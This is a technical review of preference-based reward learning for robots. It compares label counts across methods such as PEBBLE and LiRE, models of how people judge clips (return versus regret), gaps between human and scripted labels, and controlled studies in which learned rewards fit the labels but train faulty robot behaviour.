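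Learning a model of the dynamics first can save robot time rather than labels. Liu and colleagues gave PEBBLE and their own method, which learns such a model, the same number of scripted labels. In a simple maze where the robot was given its coordinates, both solved the task every time with 60 labels. PEBBLE took 350 runs, 150 to explore and 200 to train. The new method took 1,030, of which 1,000 were for learning the dynamics. A model of the dynamics doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so several users can share it. If they can share PEBBLE's exploration too, the totals are equal at five users, and the new method takes fewer runs with more than five.

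With images of the same maze and 1,000 labels, PEBBLE never reached the goal. The new method reached it in 4 of 16 attempts, and in 11 of 16 when it also had ten imperfect demonstrations.

Imagined clips also let people judge dangerous behaviour that the robot has never carried out. However, their answers are only as reliable as the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a mug will stay upright, people will approve of a motion that spills the coffee.

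### Getting more pairs from rankings

If someone prefers clip A to B and B to C, a program can infer a preference for A over C without asking. To sort 16 clips, it can insert them one at a time into a ranked list, comparing each new clip first with the middle one. That takes at most 49 answers and yields all 120 pairs. SeqRank (2023) builds short ranked lists of this kind. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces LiRE, which builds full ones. LiRE's lists separated clips into about nine levels on average, while SeqRank's had fewer than three. LiRE produced about 11 training pairs per answer. With 500 labels on each of three locomotion tasks, its policies scored higher than SeqRank's.

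The benefit probably comes from the choice of questions, because the inferred pairs don't rule out any further rewards. Any reward that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Five hundred random pairs can involve a thousand different clips, each compared only once, so that no pair is connected to another. A ranked list connects every clip in it to all the others, which raises the connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues found to matter. But one wrong answer can cause a clip to be ranked incorrectly against many others.

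### Label counts side by side

The numbers in this table are mostly budgets that researchers set in advance, not the fewest labels that would have worked. When Hejna and Sadigh halved their budgets, performance hardly changed on three of the six tasks. The studies also measure performance differently, so results are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Task | Observations | Labels from | Number of labels | Result |
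|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight MuJoCo tasks | State vector | Program | 700 | Close to training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Backflip | State vector | Researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips, judged by eye |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Cheetah, walker, quadruped | State vector | Program | 1,400 | Matched training on the true reward |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Six Meta-World tasks | State vector | Program | 2,500–50,000 | Matched training on the true reward |
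| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Backflip | State vector | Researchers | 50 | Backflip, judged by eye |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six Meta-World tasks | State vector | Program | A twentieth of PEBBLE's, after 1.5 million for pretraining | Nearly 100% success on almost all |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Reaching | State vector | Four people | 48 per policy | Better than PEBBLE for all four |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Walker | State vector | Program | 50 | 0.66 of true-reward return (PEBBLE: 0.21) |
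| Metcalf and colleagues | Sweeping | State vector | Program | 10,000 | 0.47 of true-reward return (PEBBLE: 0.28) |
| Liu and colleagues | Maze | Coordinates | Program | 60 | 100% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Maze | Images | Program | 1,000 | 25% success, 69% with ten demonstrations |

### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

The scripted teachers in the early experiments never erred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark with less perfect ones. Each teacher starts from the true reward and departs from the ideal in one way:

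- The **equal** teacher calls two clips tied if their true returns are close.
- The **skip** teacher declines to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum return.
- The **myopic** teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying the reward $t$ steps before the end by $0.9^t$. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The **mistake** teacher gives the wrong answer one time in ten.
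- The **noisy** teacher chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model.

The thresholds for ties and skips are a tenth of the total reward the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and their updated version of the 2017 method on two locomotion tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the error-free, equal and skip teachers, but often did badly with the mistake and noisy ones. A standard remedy, training on softened labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, barely helped. On the quadruped, the equal and skip teachers led to better results than the error-free one. One possible reason is that the error-free teacher always prefers one clip, however small the difference, which pushes the network to separate clips that are almost equally good.

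With one or two thousand labels, the network can't estimate how often the noisy teacher would choose each clip, and the wrong answers do more harm than good. The results therefore seem to contradict the theory, in which unlimited answers from this teacher would determine more about the reward than error-free answers.

The noisy teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. If two 50-step clips differ by 0.02 per step, their total rewards differ by 1 and the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the teacher would then err about once in 22,000 answers. The same teacher name can also mean different things in different papers. For example, Metcalf and colleagues' skip teacher discards a random tenth of the questions, however good the clips are.

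*B-Pref* also compares ways of choosing pairs. On the quadruped, choosing pairs whose outcome the reward model was unsure of worked better than choosing at random, even though the equal teacher called more of those pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than random. In the PEBBLE experiments, asking about uncertain pairs made no difference on the walker, the cheetah or the easier arm tasks, and Christiano and colleagues found that it sometimes hurt performance. It may also work less well with human raters than with simulated ones. Hejna and Sadigh noticed that the clips it selected often looked identical to a human rater, so they mixed in more random pairs and let raters skip questions. With neural networks, choosing the pairs has reduced the number of comparisons needed by less, and less reliably, than it did with short lists of features.

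### Results by 2026

Newer work relies even more on unlabelled data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, by Yang and colleagues, starts from recorded behaviour without rewards. The program learns which states tend to follow each action under many different policies, and summarises each step as a vector $B(s,a)$. It also trains one policy network whose behaviour depends on a task vector $z$, given as an extra input. To learn a new task from comparisons, the program searches for the right $z$, which has at most a few hundred numbers. The loss is convex in $z$, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The program then adjusts the whole network to the task.

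In Yang and colleagues' derivation, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B(s,a)$, and $z$ is a fixed linear transformation of the weights. Before the final adjustment, the search therefore amounts to fitting a linear reward to features the program has learned by itself, although they describe it as doing without a reward model. Like the earlier results for linear rewards, their theoretical guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour.

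The paper also reports that when a network learned the reward in the usual way on two walker tasks, the learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, while the true rewards were spread out. Policies based on the learned rewards scored much lower than policies based on the true reward. The new method outperformed earlier offline methods on locomotion, navigation and arm tasks, and often matched or beat them with substantially fewer labels.

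Label counts from offline and online tests are not directly comparable, because an offline program starts with a collection of recorded behaviour, whereas PEBBLE's robot had to discover useful behaviour during training. Online methods have also improved. *SENIOR* (2025), which selects clips with clear motion in different directions, learned from fewer labels than five earlier methods on six simulated arm tasks. The lowest counts still come from simulated locomotion or from methods that first learn from other data.

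### What the benchmarks make easy

A scripted teacher judges a segment by adding up the benchmark's reward for each step, which is exactly how the Bradley–Terry model for segments assumes that people judge. The same reward then scores the trained policy. *B-Pref*'s teachers answer less reliably, but their answers are still based on that reward, so the benchmark can't show what happens if people care about something else. In the PEBBLE experiments, a walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, so a scripted teacher would not have marked that gait down. Lee and colleagues taught the walker to use both legs with 200 answers.

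Researchers also use the true reward to tune their methods. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each task. Someone teaching a robot a new task has no true reward to tune against, so they may need more labels to get the same result.

Rewards are easier to learn from state vectors than from images. A quadratic formula in 20 numbers has only 230 coefficients apart from the constant, so a few hundred answers can reveal much about it. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the reward model received 28,224 pixel values at each step. Even with 5,500 human labels per game, the results were further from those of training on the true reward than they were with state vectors. A state vector also leaves out most of what a camera would record, such as the colour of the table or a shadow, so the reward model has fewer irrelevant features to learn from.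 *B-Pref* leaves out images because learning to interpret them is an additional problem.

The online benchmarks score the policy that trained alongside the reward. If the reward model overvalues some odd movement, the robot soon tries it, clips of it appear among the next questions, and the teacher prefers the other clips. The final reward therefore has to be accurate only for the kinds of behaviour that this policy tried. A new policy trained from scratch on the same reward might expose other errors, so some later studies train one. Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones for *B-Pref* and found them reasonably well aligned, but they used trajectories from the policy that had trained with the learned reward, and the teacher had had the most chances to correct the reward on that policy's behaviour.

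## Studies of how people compare robot behaviours

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, as a scripted teacher does, but with some noise. But someone watching a two-second clip of a moving car also sees where the car is heading, which may affect their answer.

### Return and regret

Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to hit the wall but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad happens before it ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second.

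They propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards if it does everything right. If chance plays no part, a clip A that starts in state $s_0$, ends in state $s_n$ and has return $R(A)$ has a regret of

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_n)\big]$$

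The two models give these chances that a person prefers A to B:

$$P_{\text{return}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}} \qquad\quad P_{\text{regret}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))}}$$

Suppose a car loses 5 points for a scrape and 50 for a crash. The first car starts out safe, with a value of 0, and loses no points during the clip, but by the end it can no longer avoid a crash, so its value is −50 and its regret is 50. The second car starts where the best possible outcome is a scrape, with a value of −5. It loses those 5 points and ends up safe, so its regret is 0. The return model predicts that 99% of people prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that almost everyone prefers the second.

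If the outcome of an action depends on chance, the regret of each step is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, where $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the robot's expected return if it takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. Luck doesn't affect this regret, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, both run until the task is over, and chance plays no part. Their predictions differ for short clips cut from the middle of an attempt, the kind used in most studies with neural networks.

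### What answers based on regret would determine

Knox and colleagues prove that the return model can fail to identify the best policy in three settings, even with unlimited answers. The first is when people never make mistakes, as in the gamble with a win of 9 or 11. The second is when attempts can vary in length, because comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. The third is when clips last only one step and the discount factor is unknown. For example, an arm might have to choose between 1 point now and 2 points three steps later. It should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 1.46, but not if the factor is 0.7, which makes it worth 0.69. Comparing single steps can't show which factor is right. Robot clips are nearly always longer than one step, so this problem mainly concerns chatbots, where developers usually treat a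 whole answer as one step.

If people judge by regret, unlimited answers identify the best policies in all three settings. The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero. Comparing all clips of a given length ranks them, and the top-ranked clips have zero regret, meaning that every action in them was optimal. Together, these clips contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to construct the best policies.

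If the win is 11 points, a person who judges by regret and makes no errors prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option. They prefer even the outcome in which the robot loses 10 points, because gambling was the right decision. If the win is 9, they prefer the safe option to both outcomes. Their answers therefore show which action is best, but only if people are willing to prefer a clip that ends badly. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

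Ignoring luck is also a drawback when the robot moves from a simulator to a real desk. Regret depends only on each action's average reward. In the nudged cup example, rewarding upright cups and rewarding tipped ones gave the same average in the simulator, so a person who judges by regret would give the same answers under both rewards, while a person who judges by outcomes would give different ones.

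If people judge by regret but a program uses the standard formula, a flexible enough reward model would still learn a reward with the same best policy as the true one, provided the world has no chance or discounting. In such a world, the negative of the regret is $R(A) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$, which is the clip's return after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. The model would therefore learn a shaped version of the true reward. However, the comparisons would not determine the constant added to the reward at each step, and a weighted sum of a few features usually can't represent the shaped reward.

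The regret model makes its own demanding assumption, that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of raters with little expertise. Someone who has never operated a robot arm may not know whether an awkward-looking grasp was the best one available. The regret model also takes more computation, because the program needs the optimal values under every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximate these values by calculating in advance which features a varied set of policies would collect, then using the best of those policies for each candidate reward.

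### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues needed raters who knew the true reward, so they built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the attempt. Each move loses 1 point, or 2 on brick. Cells can also contain a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1.

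The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned these rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues dropped the "can't tell" answers and all answers from anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They had designed the game so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was hard to find, which makes the test harder for the regret model.

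In a game without chance, the difference in regret between two clips is the difference in their returns plus the difference in how much each improved the van's prospects. If people judged only by return, the van's prospects would not affect their choices among pairs with the same difference in return. Knox and colleagues had enough data to test this for differences of 1 and 2 points. In both cases, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van with better prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

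They also measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, while guessing 50–50 gives 0.69. Regret did better, but both were much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, partly because a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss whatever the model predicts.

The regret model, which was the better description, also needed fewer labels. Knox and colleagues split the answers into equal batches and learned a reward from each one. With batches of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With batches of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second round of comparisons purely to improve the return model's results, and without those comparisons it did worse than driving at random.

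These results come from one small game whose reward combined known features. The participants had also just learned the point values, whereas someone teaching a robot to fold towels has no list of point values in mind.

### Moments that count more than others

Both models treat all the steps in a clip alike, but people are especially sensitive to striking moments. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore replace the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum:

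$$S = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. A neural network learns both from the labels. In clips of a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned the corner towards the goal or flipped over.

Letting the reward depend on the past makes some new tasks possible. With 300 human answers, the simulated hopping robot learned to do two backflips in one jump, which requires keeping track of how far it has already turned. A robot trained with a standard reward model failed to learn this. But the extra flexibility also increases the number of rewards that fit the same answers. Halving a moment's reward and doubling its weight can explain an answer about as well, but only the rewards are used to train the robot.

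### Human and scripted labels on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues also trained policies from both human and scripted labels on the same recorded data, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They compared their model with a standard one that scores each step separately, and with another neural network that takes the past into account but weights all steps equally. The table shows averages over four datasets in each group. The score for the arm is the percentage of successful attempts, while for the others 100 is the level of an expert policy.

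| Tasks | Labels from | Standard reward model | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Ant in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

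The standard model did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups. Its large drop on hopping and walking came entirely from the hopping robot. Results on one of the two hopping datasets varied widely, averaging 12 with a standard deviation of 30 over eight runs. Preference Transformer's scores dropped little or not at all. But in the maze it did much better than the standard model even with scripted labels, so its advantage can't come only from describing human judgement better.

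Kim and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the scripted teacher, and they describe the disagreement as "quite high" on all tasks. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred an ant that was closer to the goal but lying on its back. The people were the researchers themselves, following written instructions to mark down an ant that had fallen over, even if it was closer to the goal, and a walker that used only one leg, even if it had gone further. Some of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the instructions and the benchmark's formula. The researchers also used that formula to score the final policies, so a policy could lose points for following the instructions.

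The reported labelling times also warrant some caution. Kim and colleagues give a maximum of ten minutes for each of several sets of 500 comparisons. That would be at most 1.2 seconds per pair on average, although each clip lasts three seconds.

A more recent comparison found a smaller gap between scripted and human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that starts from ten labelled pairs per task and uses a pretrained video network to label thousands more. On seven datasets, policies averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The human labels for walking and hopping came from Kim and colleagues, while four people from outside robotics labelled the arm tasks. The paper also reports scores for the same offline learning algorithm with every reward set to zero, which show how much of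 a score comes from the recordings alone.

| Dataset | All rewards zero | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained and expert recordings | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, recordings from partial training | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half-trained and expert recordings | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
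| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Scripted labels raised the average score by 24.4 points over using no reward, and human labels raised it by 21.3, or 87% as much. The difference came entirely from the walker, where human labels led to a lower score than no reward on one of its datasets. On the four arm tasks, the two kinds of label worked about equally well.

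The comparison of human and scripted labels gives an average score of 57.6 for both sliding and sweeping. The paper's main results give the same averages, so the match is probably not a copying error. The comparison also gives a spread between runs of 5.4 for both tasks, but the main results give 7.4 for sweeping, so the 5.4 for sweeping was probably copied from the wrong row. This doesn't affect the averages.

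The comparison leaves out one hopping dataset. The researchers used human labels for it from the start because they found scripted ones ineffective even in large numbers. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite on the same dataset, where the standard model scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones. This difference suggests that details of training can matter more than whether the labels came from people or a script.

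### Choosing the clip with the lower return

In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The method starts with a rough reward written in advance, here the distance between the gripper and the object, and learns a correction to it from comparisons. With 400 answers, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE.

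The screen showed each clip's return above the animation to help volunteers decide difficult pairs. Even so, in some comparisons most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues explain that a clip with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect. Seeing the returns probably brought the volunteers' answers closer to those of a scripted teacher. People teaching a robot a new task would not have these returns to look at, so they might need to give more than 400 answers.

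### When raters want different things

Studies often combine answers from several people and fit a single reward, which treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's indecision. Suppose that 70% of the users of a walking aid always prefer a brisk gait and 30% always prefer a slow one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the brisk gait a reward 0.85 higher than the slow one, as it would for a single person who chose the brisk gait 70% of the time. The robot then walks briskly for everyone. More answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help the 30%. The fit also ignores how much each person cares, so the result would be the same if the majority had only a slight preference and the minority found the brisk gait painful.

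A single reward may not represent even the majority's preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three gaits A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward gives all three gaits the same score, although every rater has a favourite.

One solution is to learn a separate reward for each person, but then each reward must be learned from that person's labels alone. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which similar users share a reward. They want to keep the number of policies small because, in the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and repeating this for every user's policy would be very expensive.

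Their users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The method first trains part of a network on everyone's clips, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. It then keeps that part fixed and learns $K$ rewards on top of it, where the company deploying the robot chooses $K$. Two steps alternate:

1. The program assigns each user to the reward that best explains their labels.
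2. It refits each reward to the labels of its own users, and gives everyone else's labels a small weight so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

A few labels can be enough to tell which group a user belongs to. If the first group's reward gives each of a user's five labels a probability of 0.8 and the second group's reward gives each of them 0.5, the user belongs to the first group with a probability of 91%, assuming both groups were equally likely beforehand. Choosing between a few existing rewards takes much less information than learning a new one.

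Labels on single clips also determine a zero point for the reward, which comparisons between clips of equal length don't. The probability of a "good" label depends on the clip's average reward, so adding a constant to every step would change the predicted labels, but it wouldn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. However, the zero point reflects how strict the raters are, so it may not be the right one for deciding when a task should end.

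On four simulated locomotion tasks with few and noisy labels, the method grouped users more accurately than the alternatives. On three measures of overall welfare, its policies also did better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Kim and colleagues added the noise artificially and varied its strength. The tests therefore show that pooling can work when there are distinct groups, but not how many groups real robot users would form.

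### How far scripted label counts carry over

An answer that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so people who err 10% of the time must give at least 1.9 times as many answers as an error-free teacher. This is close to the result of Christiano and colleagues, whose human labels were at worst half as efficient as scripted ones.

Neural networks can do much worse than this minimum. Cao and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net on pressing a button, with a scripted teacher that gave some wrong answers. It succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. Adding a hand-written starting reward raised these success rates to 99% and 46%. A label count measured with an error-free teacher can therefore be far too low for people, by an amount that depends on what else the program can learn from.

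Random errors also differ from consistent differences of opinion. If people regularly mark down a one-legged gait that the benchmark rewards, more labels will bring the learned reward closer to what they want, but the benchmark score may stay the same or fall. Collecting more labels, even many times the scripted count, will not close that gap. If the raters fall into several groups with different preferences, each group's reward needs enough labels of its own.

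The people in these studies may also be better raters than most. Kim and colleagues labelled their own clips because they expected crowdsourced answers to be noisier, and Knox and colleagues trained and screened their participants. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests with real people are essential, partly because earlier work found that algorithms can behave differently with human and simulated feedback. Their method reduces the need for labels by first training the reward model to give low rewards to random behaviour. With simulated preferences, it significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and made none significantly worse. They also ran a user study with 16 people.

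For simulated walking and hopping, a reasonable first guess is that careful human raters would need to make twice as many comparisons as a scripted rater. There is no similar basis for estimating the number for the arm tasks on which PEBBLE needed tens of thousands of scripted labels, because nobody has collected that many human labels for them. The close match on arm tasks in the video-based study involved only ten labels per task, and most of the training labels came from the program.

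## Controlled tests of rewards that fit the labels but train bad behaviour

More labels don't guarantee a good reward, even if every label is correct. A reward model can predict nearly all held-out labels and still train a policy that scores badly on the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification and report experiments on what causes it.

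### Three arm tasks and 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm. They made sure the reward model's input, a list of numbers describing the scene, included everything the true reward depended on.

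They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced behaviours of varying quality by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions with random ones. A scripted teacher compared the resulting trajectories without error. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

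| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In Itch Scratching, it turned its last section in circles near the itch.

### Many labels on few trajectories

The 52,326 labels cover every pair among 324 trajectories (324 × 323 / 2), according to the paper's appendix. Error-free labels for all those pairs amount to a ranking of the trajectories. Building that ranking by insertion, as LiRE does, would take at most 2,405 labels, so the other 50,000 or so add no information about the true reward.

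The trajectories also resemble one another, since they all come from one expert with different amounts of randomness. A reward model can order most of them correctly by tracking anything that gets worse as the actions become more random. The test set is all 1,770 pairs among 60 further trajectories of the same kind, so a reward that relies on such a shortcut passes the test. In Zhu and colleagues' error bound, comparing the same trajectories in more combinations raises $n$ without improving coverage.

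Tien and colleagues also tried two smaller datasets, one with all 780 pairs among 40 trajectories and one with all 7,140 pairs among 120. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the number of labels grew 67-fold but the number of trajectories only 8-fold. The success rate rose from 6% to 44% to 60% in Feeding and from 4% to 5% to 10% in Reacher, but never exceeded 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest test accuracy but also the lowest true return, −42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest.

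### In front of the mouth and behind the head

The mistake in Feeding concerned the spoon's distance from the mouth. Let $d$ be that distance in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward includes the term $-\lvert d\rvert$, which penalises distance in either direction, but the learned reward behaved roughly like $-d$.

| Position of the spoon | $d$ | $-\lvert d\rvert$ | $-d$ |
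|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | −20 | 20 |

Most of the recorded attempts approach the mouth from the front, where the two reward formulas agree. A policy trained on $-d$ is rewarded for continuing past the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. As with the red and blue boxes, only comparisons on which the two formulas disagree would have helped, such as one between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head.

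The true reward depends on distance to the mouth, so this distance is not a distractor feature. The learned reward also depends on it, but has the wrong functional form.

### Ruling out a failure of reinforcement learning

A bad policy can result from a bad reward or from a reinforcement learning algorithm that failed to find the behaviour the reward favours. To check which had happened, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward. If the algorithm had failed, the policy trained on the true reward should have scored higher.

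| Task and number of labels | Learned return: trained on learned reward / on true reward | True return: trained on learned reward / on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 52,326 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding, 52,326 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching, 52,326 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |
| HalfCheetah, 780 | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| HalfCheetah, 7,140 | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 |
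| HalfCheetah, 52,326 | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

In the three arm tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward learned from 52,326 labels scored the good policy higher, and Tien and colleagues blame the poor result mainly on reinforcement learning. They think the HalfCheetah reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs.

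### What made the problem worse

**Distractor features.** The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the size of the motor commands. The reward model also received eight irrelevant inputs, including the speeds of the two joints. In the recordings, faster turning went with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose this weight is 0.01 and speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5. The error then changes the difference in reward between recordings by at most 0.05 per step, which is too little to reverse many comparisons. But the same weight would give an arm spinning at a speed of 500 an extra 5 per step.

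Removing all eight distractor features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were left in. In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help because the main mistake there involved a relevant feature.

**Network size.** With the smallest dataset, larger reward networks did worse. With the largest dataset, performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding. In Reacher, it first rose and then dropped below that of the smallest network.

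Elsewhere in the paper, a Feeding policy trained on a learned reward succeeds 97% of the time instead of 60%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a larger network probably does, because the paper reports the same divergence from the recorded data, 4.732, for this policy and for a network with three layers of 256 units. If network size is the explanation, the labels allowed both a good and a bad reward, and the network's design determined which one the program learned.

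**Label noise.** Tien and colleagues tried four imperfect teachers modelled on those of *B-Pref*. The noisy and skip teachers led to much worse policies than the error-free teacher, even though test accuracy was at least as high. In one set of tests, fewer than 3% of the noisy teacher's labels were wrong. Adding labels from this teacher seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse policies than models with an accuracy of 0.985 that had learned from less data.

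The skip teacher never gives a wrong answer, so its effect probably comes from weaker coverage, since the model gets no labels that distinguish bad behaviour from worse.

**Hidden features.** When the reward model for Feeding could not observe everything the true reward depended on, including what happened to the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information.

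In the itch-scratching task that Tien and colleagues tested, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to determine this, but a larger network, more data, error-free labels and the removal of distractor features all failed to produce a policy that scratched the itch. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. Adding that input requires someone to define a scratch in advance, which is some of the hand design that learning from comparisons is supposed to avoid.

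### Training a second policy on the same reward

Tien and colleagues mostly fixed the reward before training the policy. In online learning, the policy can turn out well even if the reward is flawed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward and training a randomly initialised policy on it.

An experiment on HalfCheetah used a fixed 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, labelled by a noisy scripted teacher, and varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five fresh policies were trained on each reward. Training the original policy for longer improved its performance but made the fresh policies perform worse.

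Their proposed explanation is that too few labels cover the transition from clumsy movement to running, where a new policy needs guidance. A policy that trains for longer between rounds of questions soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. Using more robot time for the same number of labels can therefore improve the robot while making its reward less useful for training any other robot.

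In a second experiment, a wall with a narrow doorway divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room, where the agent earns reward, and an outside room. The original policy mostly stays inside, so the 2,500 comparisons contain little about the outside. The reward network sometimes gives an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell, and a fresh policy may settle there. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

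Averaging the rewards of five networks solved the problem in this grid, and every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The networks give similar rewards where they have labels but make different errors elsewhere. If these errors are independent, averaging reduces their typical size to 45% of a single network's. Averaging wouldn't remove an error that all five networks share, such as a preference for the signed distance in Feeding.

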